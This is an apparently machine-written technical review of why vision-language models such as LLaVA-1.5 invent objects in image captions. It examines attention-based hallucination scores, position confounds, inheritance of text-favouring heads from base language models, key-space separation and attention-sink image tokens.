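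The Prelim Attention Score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses all the earlier words of the answer. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call these words the "prelim". For each object word, the score adds up a head's weights on them and averages the sum over the heads of one layer:

PAS = (1/H) Σ (attention of the object word to all earlier answer tokens)

The sum is over all H heads in the layer, where H is 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A high score suggests that the model has mentioned an object that isn't in the image. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues use the first layer because it gave the best results.

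The score's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Across three 7B models and two sets of photographs, the AUROC averaged 85.0 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for a method based on image attention. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, it was 84.2 percent. In the laboratory's June 2026 announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) describes the score as a real-time monitor and mentions medical imaging and engineering diagrams as possible uses.

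Hoang-Xuan and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a different mode of operation, in which the model effectively ignores the image. One of their own comparisons makes this doubtful. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, low attention to the image predicted inventions with an AUROC of 84.1 percent, but low attention to the request (83.9), low attention to the first token of the sequence (83.1) and high attention to the earlier answer (84.2) did about as well. A simple explanation is that the answer is the only part of the sequence that grows, so its share of attention tends to rise with every word and the other shares shrink. Any of the four shares then works as a rough count of how many words the model has written.

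Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this explanation with a baseline that used only the position of the object word in the caption. Across six models, the baseline had an average AUROC of 79.7 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for the Prelim Attention Score.

They then deleted the sentences before an object in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B, which moved the object closer to the start. For comparison, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same position. Deletion sharply lowered the Prelim Attention Score. About 98 percent of the drop was due to the object's position, and the rest to the content of the deleted sentences.

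Two further tests on the same model support the same conclusion. The score separated real from invented objects almost as well as before even when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the caption. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, it invented objects earlier in the caption, and the score's ability to separate them from real ones fell to near chance.

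So attention to earlier words does predict made-up content in ordinary captions, but mainly because both increase as the caption goes on. The hallucination heads may still contribute to hallucination. The evidence that they do comes from ablation, and the score averages over every head in the first layer, whereas these heads are in the middle and deep layers.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also have some evidence for their hypothesis that does not depend on attention. They compared the model's raw score for an object word given the actual photograph with its average score given a set of other photographs. When the photograph made little difference, the model was more likely to have invented the object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, this comparison predicted invented objects with an AUROC of 76.6 percent. It is a weaker predictor than the attention score, but it tests the hypothesis more directly.

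### Newer models

In more recent models, attention predicts hallucinations less well, but the gap between attention and position alone as predictors is wider. The table gives AUROC percentages from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Attention to earlier words (PAS) | Attention to the image | Word position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 78.8 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
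| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.9 | 76.2 | 72.2 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to earlier words predicts inventions slightly better than attention to the image does. In the other three models, attention to the image predicts them better. Attention has the largest advantage over caption position in Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.4 points for attention to the image and 3.2 for attention to earlier words, so this model's attention appears to contain some information about inventions beyond what position provides.

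All these scores average over many heads, which may hide the differences between heads that Wang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector for LLaVA-1.5 that uses each head's attention separately, along with the model's confidence and the word's position and repetition. They used it to clean up captions in three ways, which lowered the average CHAIR-S from about 52 percent to 19.4 percent. The average was 22.0 percent without the separate attention values and 36.1 percent without position and repetition. In this detector, the attention of individual heads helps to identify inventions, but much less than the word's position and repetition do.

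## How much of the preference is inherited from the base language model

Vicuna-7B, the base language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, had only text to attend to, so a head that favours text in LLaVA may still be doing what it did in Vicuna. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the heads of the two models and by repeating LLaVA's visual instruction tuning to see how quickly the heads change.

### Comparing a head with its counterpart

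Every head in LLaVA started from a counterpart in Vicuna. Yang and colleagues gave both models the same request and the same finished caption. LLaVA also received the photograph, while Vicuna, which cannot process images, received a placeholder token in the image's position. They then compared how each head and its counterpart distributed attention over the words of the caption.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison and give the calculation. For a caption of T tokens, each head has a table of T × T weights, one for each pair of caption tokens. They cut this table out of the head's full attention map, which drops the weights on the image, the system prompt and the request. They then string the entries together into one long vector for each model, a for LLaVA and b for Vicuna, and compute the cosine similarity:

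cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when the heads never put weight on the same pair of tokens. Sun and colleagues average it over captions and over the heads in each group.

| Comparison | Hallucination heads | Contrast heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, top head of each kind (Yang and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
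| MiniGPT-4 and Llama-2-7B, top head of each kind (Yang and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, group averages (Sun and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The contrast heads have the lowest scores in each ranking, and removing them hurts real objects more than invented ones. In all three comparisons, the hallucination heads are closer to the base language model than the contrast heads are. The gap is smallest in the group averages, at 0.12, so the individual heads at the top of Yang and colleagues' ranking may overstate the typical difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that hallucination heads may inherit much of their behaviour from the base model's next-word prediction. Sun and colleagues call inheritance "a potential hypothesis" that the similarities support.

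### Why a head that ignores the image scores high anyway

Vicuna never had image tokens to attend to, so LLaVA could not have inherited a preference between text and images from it. The cosine compares only how a head divides its attention among the words of the caption. The table uses made-up weights for one caption token to show what this comparison leaves out.

| Head | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Image | Similarity to the base head |
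|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base head in Vicuna | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | none | |
| LLaVA head A | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA head B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA head C | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Head B gives half of its attention to the image and still matches the base head perfectly, because its weights on the three words are in the same proportions. Head C gives the image as little attention as head A but scores 0.57, because its weights put the words in a different order. A high similarity therefore doesn't show that a head has kept a preference for text over images.

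The full calculation covers every token of the caption, and there attention to the image can lower the score. Suppose a head's text weights match Vicuna's at one word, but at the next they have the same proportions and only a quarter of the size, because the rest of the attention goes to the image. If the two words count equally, the similarity falls to 0.86. A head that hardly ever attends to the image avoids this drop. Hallucination heads attend mostly to text, so they would probably score higher than the contrast heads even if tuning had altered both kinds equally.

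The image also affects the comparison indirectly by changing the running vectors from which later heads compute their queries and keys. A head's attention among the words can therefore differ from Vicuna's even if its weights have not changed.

MiniGPT-4 probably isolates this effect. In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only a linear layer between them. The version they describe uses Vicuna as its language model, while Yang and colleagues used one with Llama-2-7B. If that language model was also kept frozen, its heads have the same weights as in Llama-2. The contrast head that scored 0.59 would then be inherited just as fully as the hallucination head that scored 0.93. The gap, the widest of the three, would come entirely from the input, which contains image tokens in one run and a placeholder in the other.

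On this reading, the cosine measures how much adding an image changes a head's attention among the words. That is close to the vision-aware head divergence of He and colleagues, which compares a head's output with and without the image. The finding that hallucination heads treat the words of a caption nearly the same with or without an image is still informative. But if every head in MiniGPT-4 is inherited, inheritance alone cannot explain why some heads promote invented objects and others promote real ones.

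A fairer comparison would use heads with similar image attention, such as head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA, which relies on text but does no harm. If this head resembles its Vicuna counterpart as closely as the hallucination heads resemble theirs, the resemblance is a general property of text-favouring heads.

The roles of image-attending heads may also depend on the base model, although it never read images. Bi and colleagues found largely the same image-attending heads in all models of a family, even though four of the six Vicuna-based models in their study kept the image encoder frozen and the other two trained it. Those models also share much of their training recipe, so the base may not be the only reason for the overlap.

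### How quickly the heads change during tuning

In their second test, Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA with an earlier state of itself. They re-ran visual instruction tuning on the 665,000 samples, which took about 5,000 steps, and measured how far the heads' attention maps had moved from their state before tuning. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It treats the attention weights as probabilities, P before tuning and Q afterwards, and compares both with their average, M:

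JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence is 0 if the attention weights have not changed. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when P and Q have no token in common. For example, a head that splits its attention 80 to 20 between two tokens before tuning and 50 to 50 afterwards has a divergence of 0.05. If the split instead reverses to 20 to 80, the divergence is 0.19.

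Yang and colleagues found that the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly, on average, than the top three contrast heads, and they call the hallucination heads "lazy". This is more direct evidence about training than the comparison with Vicuna, but it covers only six heads in one model.

The choice of heads also makes the result hard to interpret. The contrast heads were chosen because removing them from the finished model makes it worse at naming real objects. Visual instruction tuning rewards that ability, so it may well have changed these heads the most. The three hallucination heads could then have changed at an ordinary pace and looked slow only because the three contrast heads changed unusually fast. A curve for average heads would settle whether this is the case.

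Training may change most heads little, because only a few heads account for much of the attention when a model returns to the image while reasoning. In every model that *RECAP* (2026) tested, ten heads accounted for at least 53 percent of the attention at the moments when the model returned to the image most strongly. Those ten were at most 4 percent of all heads and lay mostly in the middle third of the layers.

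Softmax could also explain the slow change. Let A be a head's total image attention. If training raises the scores of all image tokens by the same small amount, A rises by about A(1 − A) times that amount. This factor is 0.24 for a head that already gives 40 percent of its attention to the image, but only 0.02 for a head that gives it 2 percent, so the same change in scores shifts about twelve times as much attention in the first head. Heads that start with very little image attention would therefore be slow to gain more, whether or not they promote invented objects.

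Targeted fine-tuning, which a later section describes, shifts the heads' attention towards the image within 200 steps. Their slow change during ordinary tuning may therefore be due more to the training objective, which does not penalize a head for ignoring the image, than to an inability to change.

### An experiment that could decide

Neither a resemblance to Vicuna nor slow change shows that inheritance causes the errors. Researchers could test this by replacing the query and key matrices of the 20 hallucination heads with random values, to remove what the heads inherited, and then repeating visual instruction tuning. In a second run they would reset 20 random heads in the same layers, and in a third they would reset none. They would then measure each model's text attention and CHAIR scores, as well as its caption quality, because resetting heads could also damage fluency.

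If the model invented fewer objects only when the hallucination heads were reset, with no loss of quality, inheritance would be a likely cause. If the reset heads went back to favouring text and promoting invented objects, the training data or the objective would be a more likely cause. Other heads might also take over the role, so the researchers would have to recompute the contrastive scores of all 1,024 heads after each run. Tuning a model of this size takes less than a day, so many laboratories could do three runs.

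Freezing the heads would test a different part of the argument. If the 20 heads keep Vicuna's weights throughout tuning and the model invents as many objects as usual, then the changes tuning normally makes to these heads have little effect on hallucination. A simpler test, which needs no training, is to copy Vicuna's weights back into those heads of the finished LLaVA. The captions should stay nearly the same if tuning has barely changed the heads.

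The closest existing experiment comes from robotics. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) studies models that produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. It compares training the component that produces the movements from a vision-language model's weights with training it from random weights. In one recorded task, this component gave 0.223 of its attention to the text when it started from pretrained weights and 0.030 when it started from random ones. Starting weights can therefore still have a large effect on text attention after training.

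The inherited attention seems to have been useful here, though. In the pretrained versions, the instruction words that received the most attention were nouns for objects and places across all the recorded tasks, and these versions succeeded more often at every model size compared. The experiment provides little direct evidence about hallucination heads, because it resets a whole component instead of chosen heads, and that component produces movements instead of captions. Still, the result suggests that resetting text-favouring heads could remove something the model needs.

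### What tuning does change

Training can redistribute attention through much of a model. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) examined prompts that give a model several captioned example images before the image it has to describe. Before instruction tuning, the model Idefics2 spread attention over the example captions in its middle and final layers. After tuning, it seemed to ignore the middle of the prompt in every layer but the first. This shift was between parts of a long prompt, and Idefics2 could already process images before the tuning, but it shows that attention does not always change slowly during training.

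The evidence on which layers need to change is better for LLaVA. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compared the internal vectors for questions about an image with those for the same questions about a written description of it. Visual instruction tuning made the two much more alike, mainly in the middle layers. They then repeated the tuning on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a newer model with 36 layers, training only those middle layers of the decoder in one run and only the remaining layers in another. The table gives the results as percentages of what full tuning achieves, with layers numbered from 0.

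| Model | Layers trained | All benchmarks | Captioning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 to 16 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 to 5 and 17 to 31 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 92.4 |
| OneVision-4B | 8 to 25 | 100.4 | 98.3 | 75.7 |
| OneVision-4B | 0 to 7 and 26 to 35 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 79.0 |

Training 11 middle layers of LLaVA's 32 worked almost as well as training all of them, and clearly better than training the other 21. Their advantage was larger on benchmarks where models depend more on the image. The number of layers mattered less than their position. When Palacios and colleagues trained eight consecutive layers at different depths, early-to-middle positions worked best in both models.

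In the version of LLaVA in the first row, layers 17 to 31 have the same weights as in Vicuna. Any hallucination heads in those layers are therefore inherited, yet the model's average score is only about 1 percent lower. Leaving deep heads unchanged does little harm, at least on these benchmarks, and they may change slowly in ordinary tuning because they have little to learn.

Hallucination could be an exception. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, and the captioning scores measure agreement with human captions rather than counting invented objects as CHAIR does. The middle layers also have their smallest advantage in captioning, and in OneVision, training the outer layers gave slightly better captions. Measuring CHAIR on the partly trained LLaVA would be a partial version of the freezing experiment and would take little extra work. However, the frozen layers would include many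 heads besides the hallucination heads, and some hallucination heads would be in the trained layers.

Palacios and colleagues also found that, even after tuning, the vectors for written descriptions were on average more informative than those for the corresponding images, most clearly in OneVision's later layers. They attribute this to the decoder's original training on text. The finding is evidence that the layers' representations inherit an advantage for text, but it does not identify the heads responsible.

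Further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive, can also shift attention towards the image. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe an image before reasoning about it. A model earned one reward for a correct answer and another if it could reach the correct answer again from its description alone. After training, attention to the image was higher in layers 0 to 7 and 14 to 27, but lower in layers 8 to 13. The largest increases were 10.2 percent in layer 6 and 9.2 percent in layer 20.

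So attention in the later layers can still change after visual instruction tuning. But Li and colleagues compared whole layers, and the increase could come from heads that already attended to the image. The sample size is also unclear, since they give it as 1,000 images in one sentence and 50 in the next. Training raised their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 51.7 to 68.9 on a hallucination benchmark. A comparison model trained on the same data without the reward for descriptions reached 66.6, so most of the improvement did not depend on that reward.

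### Models trained on images and text together

If the preference for text comes from a text-only base model, a model without such a base should have less of it. Meta's Chameleon models learned from images and text together from the start. Yang and colleagues tried switching off the hallucination heads' text attention in other models, including the largest Chameleon model, Chameleon-30B.

| Model | CHAIR-S before | CHAIR-S after | CHAIR-I before | CHAIR-I after |
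|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

In Chameleon, the share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed, while in the other models it fell by between an eighth and a third. But the share of Chameleon's captions with an invented object fell by 3.2 percentage points. Both could happen if its captions mentioned fewer objects of every kind.

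This fits the inheritance hypothesis, since reducing text attention helps least in Chameleon, the only model without a text-only base. But more than a third of Chameleon's captions still contain hallucinated objects, so hallucination does not require such a base. Joint training also includes a lot of text, from which a model can acquire a language prior. In Yang and colleagues' maps, Chameleon's contrastive scores cover about the same range as LLaVA-1.5-7B's, which suggests that some heads in Chameleon also promote hallucinated objects more than real ones.

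The weak effect may also have to do with how image information travels through Chameleon. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout to compare models trained jointly on images and text from the start with models that began as language models. They blocked the text from attending either to the image tokens or to the end-of-image token, a marker directly after the image. The table shows how closely the models' captions for COCO photographs agreed with human captions.

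| Model | Unmodified | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 (trained jointly) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the image information that reaches the text passes through the single end-of-image token, whereas in LLaVA-OneVision that token hardly matters and the text depends on the image tokens. Serra and colleagues confirmed the difference with causal patching. When they replaced the state of the end-of-image token with one from a photograph of another animal, Chameleon favoured the other animal in about 90 percent of cases and Emu3 in about 75 percent, while LLaVA-OneVision's answers did not change. The larger Chameleon behaved like the smaller one.

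A head in Chameleon can therefore give the image tokens almost no attention and still receive plenty of information about the image through the marker. Comparing its attention to text with its attention to image tokens, as is done for LLaVA, would give a misleading measure of how much it depends on the image. The marker could also have affected Yang and colleagues' intervention, though it is unclear whether they counted it as text. If they did, switching off text attention would have removed those heads' main source of image information, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

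Chameleon differs from the other models in more than its lack of a text-only base. Size may explain part of the result, since the method also did relatively little for LLaVA-1.6-34B, which has a text-only base. Serra and colleagues expect the single-token route to depend on the combination of training from scratch on images and text, learning to generate both, and using an image encoder that captures local detail more than meaning. Two other models in their study, Janus and VILA-U, generate images but began as language models, and their image information travels through many image tokens, as in LLaVA. This shows that generating images is not enough to produce the single-token route. It does not separate the effect of the language model from that of the encoder, because both models also use encoders trained to match images with text.

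The route by which image information reaches the text can also change after joint training. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a jointly trained model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens, and its captions became nearly as good without that token as with it. Isolating the effect of inheritance would require two models with the same size, encoder and training data, one starting from a text-only language model and the other from random weights. Palacios and colleagues name jointly trained models as a comparison for future work.

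## Why text tokens win the competition for attention

In LLaVA's hallucination heads, the average text token gets about 34 times the weight of the average image token. A fairly small difference in scores can produce such a ratio. Because softmax is exponential, the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

text weight / image weight = e^(text score − image score)

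A ratio of 34 requires a difference of ln 34, or about 3.5, between the scaled dot products. Before the division by √128, which is about 11.3, the dot products therefore differ by about 40, or about 0.3 for each of the vectors' 128 entries. A slight but systematic mismatch between queries and image keys would be enough to produce this difference.

The figure of 3.5 assumes that all text tokens score about the same. If 576 image tokens and 79 of 80 text tokens all score 0, and the last text token scores about 7.9, text as a whole still gets 4.75 times as much attention as the image, even though a typical text token has no advantage over an image token.

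In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that text received more than 90 percent of attention during answers to short questions, but most of that went to special tokens with little information rather than to the words of the question. The pattern was similar when they replaced the image with noise or left it out. They attributed the neglect of the image mainly to a "modality gap": image and text vectors lie in separate regions, and the language model favours the text region because it was trained on much more text.

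### Image keys and text keys lie apart

Later work looks for this gap in the keys. Each head applies the same key matrix to image and text tokens, but the image vectors come from the connector and the text vectors from the language model's vocabulary. According to *MaLoRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the two sets of keys end up in different regions, and the queries match text keys better because training on text shaped them.

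They measured the separation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar keys are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD² = average similarity of two image keys + average similarity of two text keys − 2 × average similarity of an image key and a text key

The usual similarity function gives identical keys a score of 1 and distant keys a score close to 0. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

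Zheng and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between image and text keys in the decoder's first layer. It was 0.94 to 0.95 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.57 to 0.71 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.76 in Qwen3-VL-8B, far larger than the 0.01 to 0.09 they found between two subsets of keys of the same kind.

But separation alone does not favour text. Suppose keys have two entries, with text keys near (2, 0) and image keys near (0, 2). A head with the query (2, 0) has a dot product of about 4 with text keys and about 0 with image keys, so it favours text. A head with the query (0, 2) favours the image. Both heads have the same MMD because their keys are the same. Heads that attend to the image as a whole may even need the separation, because they must distinguish image tokens from text tokens by their keys.

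What matters is how far apart the keys lie in the direction of the query. Leaving position aside, the gap between a head's average scores for a given query is exactly:

average text score − average image score = query · (average text key − average image key) / √128

If text tokens score higher on average, their keys must differ from image keys in the direction of the query. This is true by definition. The claim that training on text caused the difference needs evidence, and Zheng and colleagues measured neither the queries nor individual heads.

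*Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from scores recorded as Qwen3-VL-8B began its answers to science questions. The average score was higher for text tokens than for image tokens in every layer, and about 2.5 times as high overall. That ratio doesn't determine how much more attention text receives, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5 and 2 give the first token 20 times the weight of the second, while scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give it only 1.35 times the weight. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the paper describes the recorded values as scores before softmax in one place and as attention weights in another.

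Depth is another difficulty. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' measurements for the unmodified models on one set of questions. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed here on keys.

| Model | MMD, early layer | MMD, middle | MMD, late | JS, early layer | JS, middle | JS, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
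| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The separation between image and text keys does not seem to explain text's advantage by itself. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the keys are furthest apart in the early layers of the two Qwen models and nearly merge in the late layers. If separation alone decided the competition, text would have its greatest advantage in the early layers. *Look on Demand* finds that in LLaVA-1.6-7B the image receives more total attention than text only in the early layers, and text gradually overtakes it. The hallucination heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B also lie mainly in the middle and deep layers.

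The account could still hold, since a gap of 0.3 per entry along the query could matter a lot even if the keys overlap in most other directions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also falls less with depth, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it rises again. But neither measure of overall separation predicts which layers favour text.

### Separate adapters for image and text keys

If separated keys cause the preference, bringing them together should reduce it. Zheng and colleagues start from LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. MaLoRA gives the key matrix two such adapters, one for image tokens and one for text tokens, and a gate g between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture for each token:

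new key = old key + α × [g × image adapter's output + (1 − g) × text adapter's output]

Training adds three losses to the usual one. The first trains the gate to distinguish image tokens from text tokens. The second reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between their keys. The third preserves the geometry of the image keys, so that the model does not merge the two sets of keys by erasing differences between image patches.

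After this training, the MMD in the early layer was 0.03 to 0.18 lower than in the unmodified models. Attention from text to image rose in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most clearly in the early ones. All three models scored at least as high on every benchmark as they did with ordinary LoRA. On MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0 percent, compared with 70.3 percent after ordinary LoRA.

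An ablation on WeMath, a set of mathematical questions with pictures, makes it doubtful that moving the keys together produced these gains.

| Extra losses used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 35.00 | 68.10 |
| Gate only | 36.78 | 69.88 |
| MMD only | 36.67 | 68.16 |
| All three | 36.84 | 70.75 |

Training the gate without pushing the image and text keys closer together gives 97 percent of the full gain in LLaVA and 67 percent in Qwen3-VL. The MMD loss alone works nearly as well in LLaVA but hardly at all in Qwen3-VL. Separate adapters let the model adjust image keys without changing text keys, which could help even if the adjustment moved the two further apart.

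The comparisons of MMD and attention also use the original models as their baseline, not models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA, so fine-tuning itself might have caused part of the change. On three sets of questions with irrelevant text added, where reducing text bias should help most, MaLoRA beat LoRA by only 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. MaLoRA seems to fine-tune these models somewhat better, but its benchmark results don't confirm that key separation causes the preference for text.

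### Putting a word in place of a patch

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a text vector attracts more attention than an image vector. They used PaliGemma-3B, a small model that represents each image with 1,024 tokens. For each of 100 images, they chose eight meaningful words from a caption, found the image token closest to each word, and replaced those eight tokens with the word vectors before the first layer. They left the other image tokens unchanged.

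Attention to the replaced positions rose in the early, middle and late layers, and the same happened in Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B. Something about the vectors themselves caused the increase, since the positions and the model's weights stayed the same. Distance therefore cannot explain it, and neither can a loss computed only on text, at least not directly.

Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the advantage of text tokens to "semantic density". On their account, the image encoder has already worked out the meaning of image tokens, while text tokens still need processing and therefore receive more attention. They did find that image vectors need little further work. Copying image vectors from early layers into the last layers of PaliGemma-3B barely changed its output, whereas copying text vectors changed it drastically.

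A token's need for processing is a weak explanation for the attention it receives, though, because attending changes the vector of the token that attends, not the one attended to. A raw word might need to draw heavily on its neighbours, but that does not explain why they would draw on it. The key-space account explains the result more simply. A text vector produces a key that resembles other text keys, which the queries already match.

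The study is also too small and too loosely controlled to be conclusive. It involves 800 replacements per model. A word among a thousand patches might attract attention because it is out of place, and inserting random words or patches from another photograph would test this. The nearest word vector may differ in meaning from the patch it replaces. The preference for text is not universal even among these three models. In Qwen2-VL-2B, text tokens gave more attention to the average image token (0.0032) than to the average text token (0.0012).

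The experiment averages over heads too, so it leaves open why one head prefers the inserted word and another does not.

### Distance from the image

LLaVA and most recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens and tends to shrink as that distance grows. In LLaVA the image comes before the request, so every image token is further from the answer than any word of the request. If the request has 20 tokens, the first answer token is about 20 positions from the nearest image token and almost 600 from the furthest.

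*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links this effect to the decline of image attention during long answers. It also reports the decline in examples from Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the image's share of attention fell throughout the decoder as the share going to earlier answer tokens rose.

The growing number of text tokens could produce the same curve by itself. If every text token always gets 34 times the weight of an image token, whatever the distance, the 576 image tokens get 46 percent of the attention when there are 20 text tokens, 17 percent when there are 80, and 11 percent when there are 140, even though no score has changed. Measuring the ratio per token as the answer grows would separate the two causes. The ratio would stay constant if only numbers mattered and rise if distance lowered the image's scores.

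Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the first token of the sequence is further away than any image token and still acts as a sink. The position encoding may also make little difference to accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a two-dimensional version, which numbers image tokens by row and column instead of in one long line (*Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*). This change alone moved the average score on 17 benchmarks from 55.72 to 55.57 with one image encoder and from 50.58 to 50.59 with another. However, benchmark scores are only an indirect guide to attention.

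Distance could explain why some heads favour text more than others, unlike causes that apply equally to the whole model. Rotary encoding rotates some pairs of entries in the query and key vectors quickly and others slowly. A head that relies on the fast pairs can favour the words just before the current one, while a head that relies on the slow pairs is less sensitive to distance. This explanation would suit heads that maintain grammar, which need nearby words and would neglect the image because it is far away. It fits hallucination heads less clearly, since nothing suggests that they attend only to the nearest words.

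RAVE corrects the scores without settling what caused the gap. It adds a learned amount between −1 and 1 to the scores of image tokens, calculated from queries and keys before rotation. Adding 1 to every image token's score would multiply the image's weight relative to text by 2.7 and cut a total text-to-image ratio of 4.75 to about 1.75. The correction improved results even though it is smaller than the full shift of 3.5. A model built on Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 on nine benchmarks without it, 32.1 with it in every head, and 32.8 with it in a quarter of the heads.

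### Image tokens that absorb attention

Some of the attention that does reach the image goes to tokens that contribute little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, found such tokens with the logit lens, which converts a token's vector at each layer into the closest word in the vocabulary. For a patch that shows a phone, the words are meaningless at first and become "phone" after layer 20. For a few background patches, the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", recurs across the layers. Chen and colleagues call the tokens for these background patches "inert tokens".

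In LLaVA-1.5, about 1 percent of the image tokens are inert, or roughly six per photograph, but three quarters of these are among the 5 percent that receive the most attention. Masking them hardly changes the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects, so they are attention sinks.

Inert image tokens cannot explain why text gets more attention than the image, because attention to them counts as image attention. If anything, they make the image's share look larger than its useful part. For example, a head might put 0.80 of its attention on text and 0.20 on the image, with half of the image's share going to inert tokens. If those tokens were removed, softmax would spread their weight over the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so text would rise to 0.89 and the useful patches only from 0.10 to 0.11.

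This may be why suppressing inert tokens does not help. When Chen and colleagues added suppression to a method that strengthens attention to the image in selected heads, the hallucination rate CHAIR-S rose from 18.2 percent to between 19.0 and 20.2 percent.

Some heads that appear to favour the image attend mostly to its inert tokens. When Chen and colleagues used total image attention to choose which heads to strengthen, the captions' F1 score was 65.8, compared with 76.7 when they left inert tokens out of the total. They also report that, in the 300 heads with the most image attention, inert tokens receive a larger share of it when the model names an object that is not in the image. That comparison does not control for the object's position in the caption, which distorted similar comparisons in earlier work.

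The sinks seem to form early in training. After connector alignment but before visual instruction tuning, almost all attention, presumably meaning attention to the image, already went to inert tokens. In LLaVA's usual recipe, the decoder at that stage is still the original Vicuna, which has not been trained on images. Its heads can evidently attend to some image tokens anyway, but the ones they favour are useless.

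### A loss that scores only text

LLaVA's training objective scores only the words of the answer, so attending to the image does not reduce the loss when the preceding words are enough to predict the next one. They often are, so a model can reduce much of its loss without the image. In *Look on Demand*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 57 percent of the questions correctly with neither the image nor a written hint, and 82 percent with the image.

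In their work on visual representation, Li and colleagues note that this objective does not directly reward the decoder for keeping image tokens distinct. They found that image token vectors grow more alike in the deeper layers. If their keys also grow alike, a query that matches the dog will match the empty grass almost as well, and attending more to the image will add little information.

To test this, they added a training objective for images. Their method, LaVer, hides some image tokens and trains the decoder to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself produces for them when nothing is hidden. A further penalty keeps the model from giving all image tokens similar vectors, which would make the task easy. Attention to the image increased, and the average benchmark score with one image encoder rose from 55.72 to 57.87.

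Part of this gain came from two other changes in LaVer, which also lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions and uses the two-dimensional position encoding. These changes alone brought the average to 56.43, so the image objective added about 1.4 points. Without the penalty for similar vectors, the image objective lowered the average to 53.76.

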